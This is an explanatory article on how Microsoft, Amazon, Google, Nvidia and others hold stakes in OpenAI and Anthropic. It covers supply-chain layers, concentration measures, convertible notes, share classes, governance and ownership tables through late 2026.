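# Big Tech stakes in AI labs and the concentration of cloud and chip partnerships

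## The layers of the AI industry and the companies in them

A small number of companies, known in the industry as labs, train the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The two most prominent are OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Neither started with chips, data centres or money on the scale it came to need, but larger technology companies had all three. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chip designer Nvidia have each bought a minority stake (less than half) in at least one of the two labs. The four also supply the labs with chips or computing, and they train their own models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also resell the labs' models to their customers.

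Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union have looked into these ties. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which is still a good guide to how the industry is structured. But its evidence stops in January 2025, so its figures are out of date, and the staff made no finding on whether anyone had broken the law.

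### From the chip factory to the customer

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls a company upstream of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work, and calls the receiving company downstream. The chain has five main layers.

Chip fabrication is the furthest upstream layer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to order from other companies' designs and sells them to the next layer. Fabrication requires lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and advanced packaging, which joins processors and fast memory into a single unit.

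Chip designers decide what those chips do. Most of the chips that matter here are accelerators, which carry out many calculations in parallel. Developers use them to train a model and then to run it each time somebody types a question, which is called inference. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators, leave the manufacturing to companies like TSMC, and sell the hardware itself, mostly to companies that run data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design accelerators, but according to FTC staff, as of January 2025 outside customers could use those chips only by renting time on them in the designer's own cloud.

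Cloud companies install the accelerators in data centres, connect them with fast networks, power and cool them, and rent the resulting computing capacity, or compute, to the labs. The three largest American cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are often called hyperscalers. Few companies operate at this scale, partly because it is so expensive to enter the market. By the middle of 2024, Microsoft's capital spending had reached $19 billion in a single quarter, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. Labs also buy from smaller clouds, but usually alongside a hyperscaler.

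A lab uses that compute to train a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other people build products on. It first trains the model on a large amount of text (about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for Meta's Llama 3 in 2024), then adjusts the model's behaviour using human judgements of its answers. The result is a set of numbers called weights. Some developers let anyone download the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models private and charge customers to send requests to the models on a server.

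Distribution gets the model to those customers. A lab can sell directly, through its own chatbot or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. It can also sell through a hyperscaler, which lists the model in its cloud catalogue or builds it into products such as office software. The same hyperscaler may therefore sell compute to the lab and sell the lab's model to customers. Cen and colleagues point out that "upstream" and "downstream" lose their clear meaning when the links form a loop like this.

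### One company in several layers

The table shows where seven of the companies sit. It has no column for fabrication because none of the seven manufactures its own chips.

| Company | Chip design | Cloud data centres | Models it trains | Distribution | Stake in OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Sells compute | Nova | Own products; resells labs' models | Yes |
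| Microsoft | Maia | Sells compute | MAI | Own products; resells labs' models | Yes |
| Google | TPU | Sells compute | Gemini | Own products; resells labs' models | Yes |
| Nvidia | GPUs, its main business | Supplies the clouds | Nemotron | Mainly through other companies | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Mainly for its own use | Llama | Own apps | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Buys compute | GPT | ChatGPT, API, hyperscalers | n/a |
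| Anthropic | In development | Buys compute; plans its own sites | Claude | Claude apps, API, hyperscalers | n/a |

Amazon rents computing capacity to Anthropic, some of it on chips that Amazon designed, and owns part of the company. It also sells Claude to its cloud customers alongside Nova, its own competing family of models. Google has the same relationships with Anthropic, and Microsoft has them with OpenAI. Like an ordinary investor, a hyperscaler may want the lab it partly owns to do as well as possible, but it also earns money when the lab's computing bill goes up and may lose a sale when the lab wins a customer.

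The models column needs careful reading. All seven companies are among the 36 "major model providers" that Cen and colleagues used as a starting point for the web searches behind their map, but that list is not a ranking. Nvidia's business also differs from OpenAI's, because Nvidia gives away many of the models it trains, which helps it sell chips.

The labs have begun to move into chips and data centres. Anthropic confirmed on 5 August 2026 that it was building a team to design its own chips (Liu, *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders*, 2026). It followed Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Samsung would reportedly manufacture the chips (Martindale, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, 2026). Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). These plans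 will take years to carry out, and for now both labs rent most of their computing capacity.

### Why labs need so much money and compute

More compute has tended to produce better models. One of the three hyperscalers wrote, in a document it gave the FTC, that the quality of results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources" available. Labs also need accelerators to run their models for customers, so they need more as they gain customers.

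Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% the quarter before, as Dina reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). That exceeded the total for the first half of the year, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives as just under $9 billion.

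Anthropic's accounts do not really support the conclusion that it needs investors to cover its losses. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion against operating expenses of $17.5 billion, a small operating loss for a company of its size, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). When the company first published its accounts in October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion of it.

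The money invested in AI labs backs their commitments to buy compute. Data centres take years to build, and their builders want customers who are bound to pay for them. Labs can rent capacity for short periods instead, but at a higher price. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments and told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under a multi-year contract. Labs therefore sign long contracts well before they have the customers to pay for them. Nolan puts Anthropic's total spending commitments at about $895 billion, none of it already paid and most of it for compute and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would take about thirteen years to earn that much.

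That comparison is too harsh, since Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and has grown about twelvefold since. But the contracts assume that much of this growth will continue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off. A supplier that signs such a contract takes a risk on the lab's future whether or not it owns any shares. A hyperscaler is well placed to take that risk because it can provide both cash and capacity, and it knows from its own cloud business how fast demand is growing.

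### How the investments began

Big technology companies used to buy the AI businesses they wanted outright. Google bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014 for a reported sum of more than $500 million, and DeepMind's team now builds Gemini. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 for a reported $370 million, and Annapurna now designs Trainium. But in 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI without taking it over. Its investment had reached $13.75 billion by October 2024, although Microsoft described $13 billion of that as funding commitments, which may not all have been paid. Google invested $550 million in Anthropic in early 2023 and agreed that October to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon also agreed to invest in Anthropic in 2023, and by November 2024 it had announced a total of $8 billion. Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider and, with the second half of the money,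 its main partner for training models, and it agreed to use Amazon's chips.

At that point the industry seemed to be split into two camps, with Microsoft and OpenAI in one and Anthropic and its two hyperscalers in the other. The camps have since broken up. According to Caproasia, in November 2025 Anthropic was to receive up to $10 billion from Nvidia and up to $5 billion from Microsoft, which made OpenAI's largest early backer an investor in its closest rival. OpenAI, which had relied on Microsoft for its computing, signed large contracts with other cloud companies during 2025, including Amazon. Williams lists Anthropic's compute commitments by October 2026 as being with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which trains a rival model called Grok. Having several investors does not mean that a lab is controlled by them. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to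 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the company's shares began trading, the holders of its non-voting shares are "primarily strategic business partners", while a single share belonging to the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

### How economists measure concentration

Whether an industry is in too few hands is partly a question of arithmetic. Competition authorities usually start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, take each firm's share of the market in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

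HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose three firms have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market. The index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest firm has half the sales but accounts for about two thirds of the index. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Here that is about 2.6, so this market is a little more concentrated than one with three equal firms.

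A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. In the example, a merger of the two smaller firms would add 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 points and bring the total to 5,000.

Guideline 1 of the 2023 merger guidelines from the Department of Justice and the FTC defines a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. A market split equally among five firms has an index of 2,000, while one split equally among six has an index of 1,667. If a merger raises a market's index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, the agencies presume that the merger harms competition unless the companies show otherwise.

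Measured concentration depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of the market, and it differs widely between layers of the AI industry. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts cloud computing at 1,410 and the use of leading models at about 1,150, both below the American threshold for high concentration. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the most advanced lithography scores 10,000, the maximum. A high score does not prove market power, since a firm may have won its share by being better.

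The formula also treats every firm as independent, which is a problem for the companies in the table. If the firm with 50% of the market in the example bought a fifth of the firm with 30%, the index would still be 3,800, but the larger firm would collect a fifth of its rival's profits and have a little less reason to take customers from it.

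## What an investment in an AI lab gives the investor

Most stakes in AI labs are more complicated than the one-fifth holding in that example. Technology companies have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic by buying non-voting shares, making loans that convert into shares, taking a capped share of future profits, and promising to pay more later if the lab reaches a target. These instruments pay off differently, and most give the investor a much larger share of the lab's value than of control over its decisions.

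### Shares with and without votes

An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of any dividends and, if the company is sold or wound up, part of the proceeds left after the company has paid its debts. Fast-growing companies seldom pay dividends, so their shareholders make money by selling the shares for more than they paid. Shareholders can also vote, usually on the election of directors and large decisions such as a merger.

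A company can separate ownership from voting power by issuing several classes of share. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the public bought Class A shares at $83 each, with one vote per share. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on dividends and value but no vote, except where the law requires one. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. If either sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain a vote, so the seller shouldn't have to accept a lower price for them. Lichtenberg compares the arrangement to Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997, when Microsoft also took shares without votes.

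Anthropic sold another $26 billion of Class N shares at the same $83 price to seven chip and cloud suppliers, who paid at the closing on 20 November. Each had agreed to spend a fixed sum, whatever the share price. Google's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares. At $74, the middle of the price range Anthropic first advertised, it would have bought 135 million. An investor who buys this way profits only if the lab does better than the market already expects. Amazon's position is very different because it fixed its price when Anthropic was much smaller.

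### Amazon's convertible notes in Anthropic

A convertible note is a loan that the lender may exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. If the borrower does badly, the lender can ask for its money back, and it stands ahead of the shareholders in the queue. If the borrower does well, the lender takes the shares. Leaving aside interest and the risk that the borrower cannot pay, the note is worth whichever is larger:

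value = max(P, N × S)

Here P is the sum lent, N is the number of shares it converts into, and S is the price of a share.

Amazon lent Anthropic money through convertible notes in 2023 and 2024. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. Each million dollars lent converts into about 478,000 shares at the lower price or 198,000 at the higher one, which were worth $39.7 million and $16.4 million respectively at the IPO price.

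*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes its totals from Anthropic's final prospectus. Amazon's notes have a principal of $6.2 billion and convert into 1.84 billion shares, an average of $3.37 each. At a share price of $83, those shares are worth $152.8 billion, about 25 times what Amazon would receive in repayment. The share price would have to fall by 96% before repayment was worth more. The notes account for about a third of the roughly $18 billion that Amazon has paid into Anthropic, but more than half of the shares it owns or could own.

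Amazon has nevertheless converted only a small part of its notes. At the IPO it exchanged some for 293 million shares and the rest for new "rollover" notes, which convert into another 1.55 billion shares. It also received 1.64 billion shares in exchange for preferred stock, the type of share that private companies usually sell to investors. The table shows what Amazon owns now and what it would own if all the notes converted.

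| | Amazon's shares | All shares | Amazon's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the IPO | 1.94 billion | 13.22 billion | 14.6% |
| If every note converted | 3.48 billion | 14.77 billion | 23.6% |

Anthropic would have to issue new shares for the conversion, which is why the total also rises. Only Amazon would receive them, so every other holder's stake would shrink, with Google's falling from 13.4% to about 12.0%. In a sense, buyers of Anthropic's public shares already bear this dilution, since they know the notes exist and that Amazon has every reason to convert them. Mowshowitz treats the notes as effectively converted.

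Amazon's notes can convert into Anthropic shares only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12% of Anthropic. Amazon could have waived this limit for the IPO but chose not to. At the end of each quarter, more notes convert if there is room under the limit, for example because Anthropic has issued new shares to others or Amazon has sold some of its own. Anthropic repays in cash any notes that have not converted by maturity.

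Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic despite its 12% limit, apparently because the limit uses a wider count of shares, though neither Lichtenberg nor Cape Fear Advisors explains the difference. Amazon's former preferred stock alone is 12.4% of the 13.22 billion shares in the table, so on that count Amazon could not have converted any notes. Its 1.94 billion shares are 12% of about 16.1 billion. Cape Fear Advisors arrives at 18.1 billion by adding employee stock options, Amazon's remaining notes and everything else that Anthropic may have to issue to the existing shares, so 16.1 billion is a plausible total for a contract that counts only some of these.

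Google has its own ownership limit of 14.99%, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026). It agreed to buy $10 billion of shares alongside the IPO. If that purchase had put it over the limit, Google would have received fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Such a limit restricts how many shares an investor holds on a given day, but does much less to restrict its potential gain. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's shares, but its profits and losses are close to those of an investor with 23.6%.

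### Capped profits and shares of revenue

Microsoft's returns on its early investments in OpenAI were capped. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and to raise outside money it set up a company that limited what investors could earn, with anything beyond the limit going to the nonprofit. FTC staff, relying on press reports, put the maximum Microsoft could receive from OpenAI's profits at $92 billion as of January 2025, about seven times the $13 billion it had committed by then. OpenAI dropped the caps when it reorganised in October 2025 and gave its investors ordinary stock instead. Amazon's notes have no cap, and at the IPO price they were already worth 25 times the loan.

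A share of a lab's revenue pays from the first sale, while a share of its profits, capped or not, pays nothing while the lab makes losses. Suppose a lab has $10 billion in revenue and $11 billion in costs in a year. An investor with a right to 20% of the profits gets nothing. A cloud company with a right to 10% of the revenue gets $1 billion, which doubles the lab's loss to $2 billion. The two also have different incentives, because a company with a share of revenue gains whenever the lab sells more, even if the lab loses money on each sale.

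Press reports suggested that the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships all included revenue sharing, including on sales the labs made directly through their own APIs. FTC staff found documents confirming revenue sharing in more than one partnership, but the public version of their report redacts how it works. If the press reports are right about direct sales, a cloud provider can lose a customer to the lab's own service and still collect part of what the customer pays.

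### Warrants and money that depends on milestones

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price. If the shares rise above that price, the holder can buy them and gain the difference. If they don't, the holder can let the warrant lapse and lose nothing. Investors sometimes receive warrants as an added incentive to invest, and a supplier can also give them to a customer in return for large orders.

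On 18 September 2026, Akamai, a cloud company that has agreed to supply computing to Anthropic, gave Anthropic a warrant to buy its shares. *What the Next Billion Costs* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains the terms. The warrant covers 7.74 million shares, about 5.4% of Akamai, at $111.33 each, the average market price over the previous 30 trading days. Anthropic earns the right to buy 40% of them when it makes its first payment under the contracts the two companies signed that day. It earns the right to another 20% each time its commitments beyond the $11.6 billion it had already promised pass $3 billion, $6 billion and $9 billion. Akamai can take shares back if Anthropic makes a commitment and then doesn't pay.

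Each of the later steps gives Anthropic 1.55 million shares for $3 billion of orders. If Akamai's share price rose to $150, Anthropic could make a profit of $38.67 per share, or about $60 million in all, which would be like a 2% discount on the orders. The discount grows with Akamai's share price and costs Akamai no cash.

Investors also make funding conditional on milestones. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the contracts that Anthropic published with its October filing allowed Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Some of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. American securities rules let companies redact terms they regard as confidential and not material, and Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't tell how hard they are to reach.

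Milestones can tie an investor's share purchases to a lab's chip purchases. In July 2026, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), AMD paid $2.5 billion of this total at the IPO without waiting for the milestones. Anthropic will therefore receive no new money for the first $2.5 billion of milestone funding, and up to $2.5 billion is still conditional. Google's $10 billion purchase similarly reduced the further conditional funding under its agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion.

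Announcements of AI investments often give the full sum, including money the lab may never receive. The investor avoids paying for growth that doesn't happen.

### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of share, and only two of them carry any claim on its profits.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, other investors | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
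| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. When the founders agree, they decide the outcome by themselves, because they hold a fixed 50.1% of the total that new shares can't dilute. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two ways this control can weaken. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If fewer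 than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days, the founders lose their 50.1%.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, whose job is to help it balance profit against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. In October 2026, one of its five seats was vacant and the others were held by Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Investors have no part in the choice, nor do the founders as shareholders, but the trustees must give a committee of Anthropic's board advance notice of an appointment.

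On paper, the Trust controls the board and the founders control almost everything else that shareholders vote on. But Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. In his view, the founders will run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust will run it afterwards. Rijo found two agreements that give the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes of charities that own Anthropic shares. The charities cannot revoke these agreements.

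None of these arrangements gives a hyperscaler a path to formal control. If Amazon converted all its notes and sold all its shares to a single buyer, that buyer would own almost a quarter of the company and have Class A votes, but it could not outvote the founders or choose a majority of the board. Even if the founders' share lapsed, Amazon's Class N shares would carry no general vote.

Giving up votes also affects disclosure. Companies that sell shares to the public have to list their main owners and their dealings with them, but Anthropic's filing defines those owners by their voting shares. Amazon and Google have none, and Cape Fear Advisors found that this left Anthropic's largest business relationships out of the related-party sections. Anthropic describes them elsewhere in the filing, but readers have to piece the details together.

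### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI separates profit from control differently. In October 2025 its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group PBC. Like Anthropic, OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation can appoint and replace OpenAI Group's directors. It also has a large financial interest in the company, whereas the Long-Term Benefit Trust gains nothing if Anthropic's value rises. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

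Microsoft has had connections to OpenAI's board, though never the power to appoint it. FTC staff note that one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. This was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. Microsoft later had a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A company spokesperson said then that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its main backers. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft also has a licence to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

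### Influence without votes

A contract can give a supplier or lender rights that a shareholder would normally need votes to obtain. The best evidence on these rights comes from the FTC staff report. At least one partnership let the cloud company's senior executives consult with the lab or advise it. One gave the cloud company input on a subject redacted in the public report, and at least one gave it advance notice of important decisions. Staff did not name the partnerships. An investor can't block a decision with advance notice alone, but it has time to object, negotiate or prepare a competing product.

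Other terms limited what a lab could do with its own models. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own API before launching it on the cloud company's service, and it had to keep the two versions at the same standard. Over these releases, the contract gives the cloud company more control than a 14.6% voting stake would, because a shareholder with that stake could be outvoted every time, while a lab that breaks the contract risks being sued.

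A supplier that finances its customer also has leverage over it, even without a board seat, because it can make a breach of contract expensive. Broadcom, which designs chips and supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, is due to receive about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Rijo describes an agreement from March 2026 under which Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of this in notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", the rate is 13%. A billion dollars in notes left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at the normal rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

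Milestones can also give an investor leverage, because it may be able to relax a target that the lab is about to miss and ask for something in return. This leverage has weakened at Anthropic. Google's and AMD's remaining conditional investments total $12.5 billion, while Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the sale to its suppliers. A lab with that much cash can forgo a milestone payment much more easily than it can go without chips.

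Investors have used both their financial rights and their rights to information. Amazon converted notes, and Google fully exercised an option to buy shares. FTC staff found that one cloud company had access to its partner's customer numbers and looked at weekly figures on how the partner's revenue was changing.

There is much less evidence of investors using contracts to steer a lab's decisions. FTC staff wrote only that companies had exercised their consultation and notice rights to varying degrees, and gave no example of a lab changing course as a result. Zinner writes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights covering late rent and the release of funds, but that this doesn't show they have used those rights to pressure the company. This is weak evidence either way, because such pressure would usually happen in private, and a lab that expected an investor to object might drop a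 plan before anyone invoked a contract.

The clearest public case of an investor influencing a lab is Microsoft's response after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Microsoft's influence did not depend on votes or, as far as anyone knows, on a consultation right. It had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Within three days Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him, and most of the staff threatened to go. Nadella said in an interview that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and that Microsoft also had the people, computing capacity and data. The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. Microsoft got its observer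 seat afterwards.

The staff's threat to leave probably mattered more than anything Microsoft did, but it was credible because Microsoft could offer them jobs, along with the computing capacity and legal rights to continue the same work. Microsoft could do this because of its cloud business and its licence, and it would have been in much the same position with no claim on OpenAI's profits.

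## Who holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft owned about 25% of OpenAI at the end of June 2026 and is probably still its largest shareholder. Amazon is Anthropic's largest shareholder, with 14.6%. Anthropic's ownership is better documented because it has published a prospectus, the detailed description of its business and finances that a company must file before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI hasn't published one, so most of what outsiders know about its owners comes from the owners or the press.

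OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the American securities regulator, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A company can keep such a draft confidential until 15 days before it starts marketing its shares. Sam Altman called September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

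Microsoft reports its stake in OpenAI in its annual report for the year to 30 June 2026. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, published its stake on 10 November. Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a summary in Chinese, gives it as about 13%. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% dates from the reorganisation of October 2025, when employees and other investors held 47%, according to Parameter.

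The percentages for Amazon's and Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI are press estimates. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* repeats the Financial Times's estimate for Amazon, and Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calculated Nvidia's from the money it had agreed to invest. The Information reported that Nvidia had since paid in full, according to ifeng's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026). For Anthropic, the only important number from outside the prospectus is the unpaid part of Amazon's commitment, which *Anthropic IPO Preview* takes from Amazon's quarterly report of 31 July.

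| Lab | Holder | Paid in | Promised but not paid | Percentage | Date | Where the percentage comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | About $18bn | $15bn, conditional | 14.6% (23.6% if all its notes convert) | 19 Nov 2026 | Filing, via Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Google | About $33bn | $10bn, conditional | 13.4% | 19 Nov 2026 | Filing, via Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | $10bn | Unclear | 0.9% | 19 Nov 2026 | Filing, via Cape Fear Advisors |
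| Anthropic | AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners | $6bn at the IPO | Up to $2.5bn from AMD, conditional; Microsoft unclear | 0.5% together | 19 Nov 2026 | Filing, via Cape Fear Advisors |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $11.9bn | $1.1bn | About 25% | 30 June 2026 | Filing by Microsoft |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | None | None | 26% | Oct 2025 | Press report of the reorganisation, Parameter |
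| OpenAI | SoftBank | $64.6bn | None | About 13% | 10 Nov 2026 | Filing, via Sina |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $50bn | None | About 5% | 31 July 2026 | Press estimate, via Insider Monkey |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | $30bn | None | 3.5% to 4% | Mar 2026 | Press estimate by Siegler |

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia together own about a third of OpenAI. The technology companies listed for Anthropic own about 30% of that lab and would own about 37% if Amazon converted all its notes.

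The Anthropic percentages are slightly out of date. They assume 13.22 billion shares, but within a day the banks that ran the IPO used their option to buy more. This raised the offering from $81.3 billion to about $93.5 billion, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The extra 147 million shares reduce Amazon's stake to 14.5% and Google's to 13.3%.

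The size of each stake in Anthropic depends on which shares are counted. The 13.22 billion total includes 847 million shares that Anthropic contributed to its Public Benefit Fund and that an Anthropic subsidiary holds. Without those, Amazon has 15.7% and Google 14.3%. Including everything Anthropic may have to issue brings the total to 18.1 billion shares, of which Amazon has a claim on 19.2% and Google on 9.8%. Microsoft gives its OpenAI stake "as converted", which treats securities that can turn into ordinary shares as though they already had, so Amazon's 19.2% is probably a fairer comparison with Microsoft's 25% than the 14.6% that most newspapers printed.

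### How Amazon and Google built their stakes in Anthropic

In April 2026 Amazon committed up to $25 billion to Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion. According to InterCapital, it would pay $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion as Anthropic reached milestones. Amazon still had $15 billion left to pay at the end of July, so it must have paid $10 billion of the new money within about four months, which fits Lichtenberg's total of $18 billion. Amazon's obligation to provide the rest expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the IPO counts as one, Anthropic has until May 2029 to meet the remaining conditions.

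Google owns slightly less of Anthropic than it did in early 2025, although it has since invested about ten times as much as it had before. Court documents showed in March 2025 that it owned about 14%. In April 2026 it promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, with $10 billion payable immediately and $30 billion depending on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Google has now paid all but $10 billion of that, so it has invested about $30 billion since April, compared with about $3 billion in all the years before.

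As Anthropic's valuation has risen, a billion dollars has bought a smaller share of the company. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025, when a billion dollars would have bought about 1.6%. At the IPO price its shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, and a billion dollars bought 0.09%. Over the same period, Anthropic issued shares to other investors, which diluted Google's existing stake.

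Amazon has invested about half as much as Google in Anthropic, but it will own almost twice as many shares if all its notes convert. Its average cost would then be a little over $5 a share, compared with between $18 and $19 for Google. Most of the difference comes from Amazon's convertible notes of 2023 and 2024. On the shares they already own, the two companies had a combined paper profit of roughly $260 billion at the IPO price. Amazon had already recorded much of its part, including a $50.5 billion increase in the value of its Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

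Before the prospectus came out, press estimates of these stakes varied widely, and some put Amazon and Google at around 8% each. Siegler argued in March 2026 that those were too low, because they were calculated from the gains the two companies had reported and left out the convertible notes. He used company filings and court documents to estimate stakes of about 13% for Google and 22.4% for Amazon, including its notes. His estimates are close to the prospectus figures, though partly by luck, since both companies invested billions more after he wrote.

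Anthropic's seven co-founders each own between 237 million and 241 million shares, about 1.8% of the company. Together they own about 12.7%, less than either Amazon or Google, but they control the general vote. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, no venture capital firm owns more than 5%. Lightspeed Venture Partners, which led a $3.5 billion round in March 2025, owns less than 2%.

### The $26 billion private placement

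In a private placement, a company sells shares directly to chosen buyers instead of offering them to the public. The seven suppliers in Anthropic's placement would buy at the IPO price, and only if the IPO went ahead, though it could proceed without them. Anthropic paid the banks no commission on these shares, which saved it about $176 million at the rate it paid on the rest. The suppliers did not sign a lock-up, a common IPO agreement not to sell shares for a set period.

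| Buyer | Paid | Shares | Part of Anthropic | Had it promised this money earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10bn | 120.5 million | 0.91% | Yes, in April 2026 |
| Nvidia | $10bn | 120.5 million | 0.91% | Probably, in November 2025 |
| AMD | $2.5bn | 30.1 million | 0.23% | Yes, in July 2026 |
| Microsoft | $1bn | 12.0 million | 0.09% | Unclear |
| Broadcom | $1bn | 12.0 million | 0.09% | No known promise |
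| Micron | $1bn | 12.0 million | 0.09% | No known promise |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5bn | 6.0 million | 0.05% | No known promise |

Most of the $26 billion was probably not new money. Google and AMD together bought $12.5 billion, which was part of what they had already committed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) also notes this about Google.

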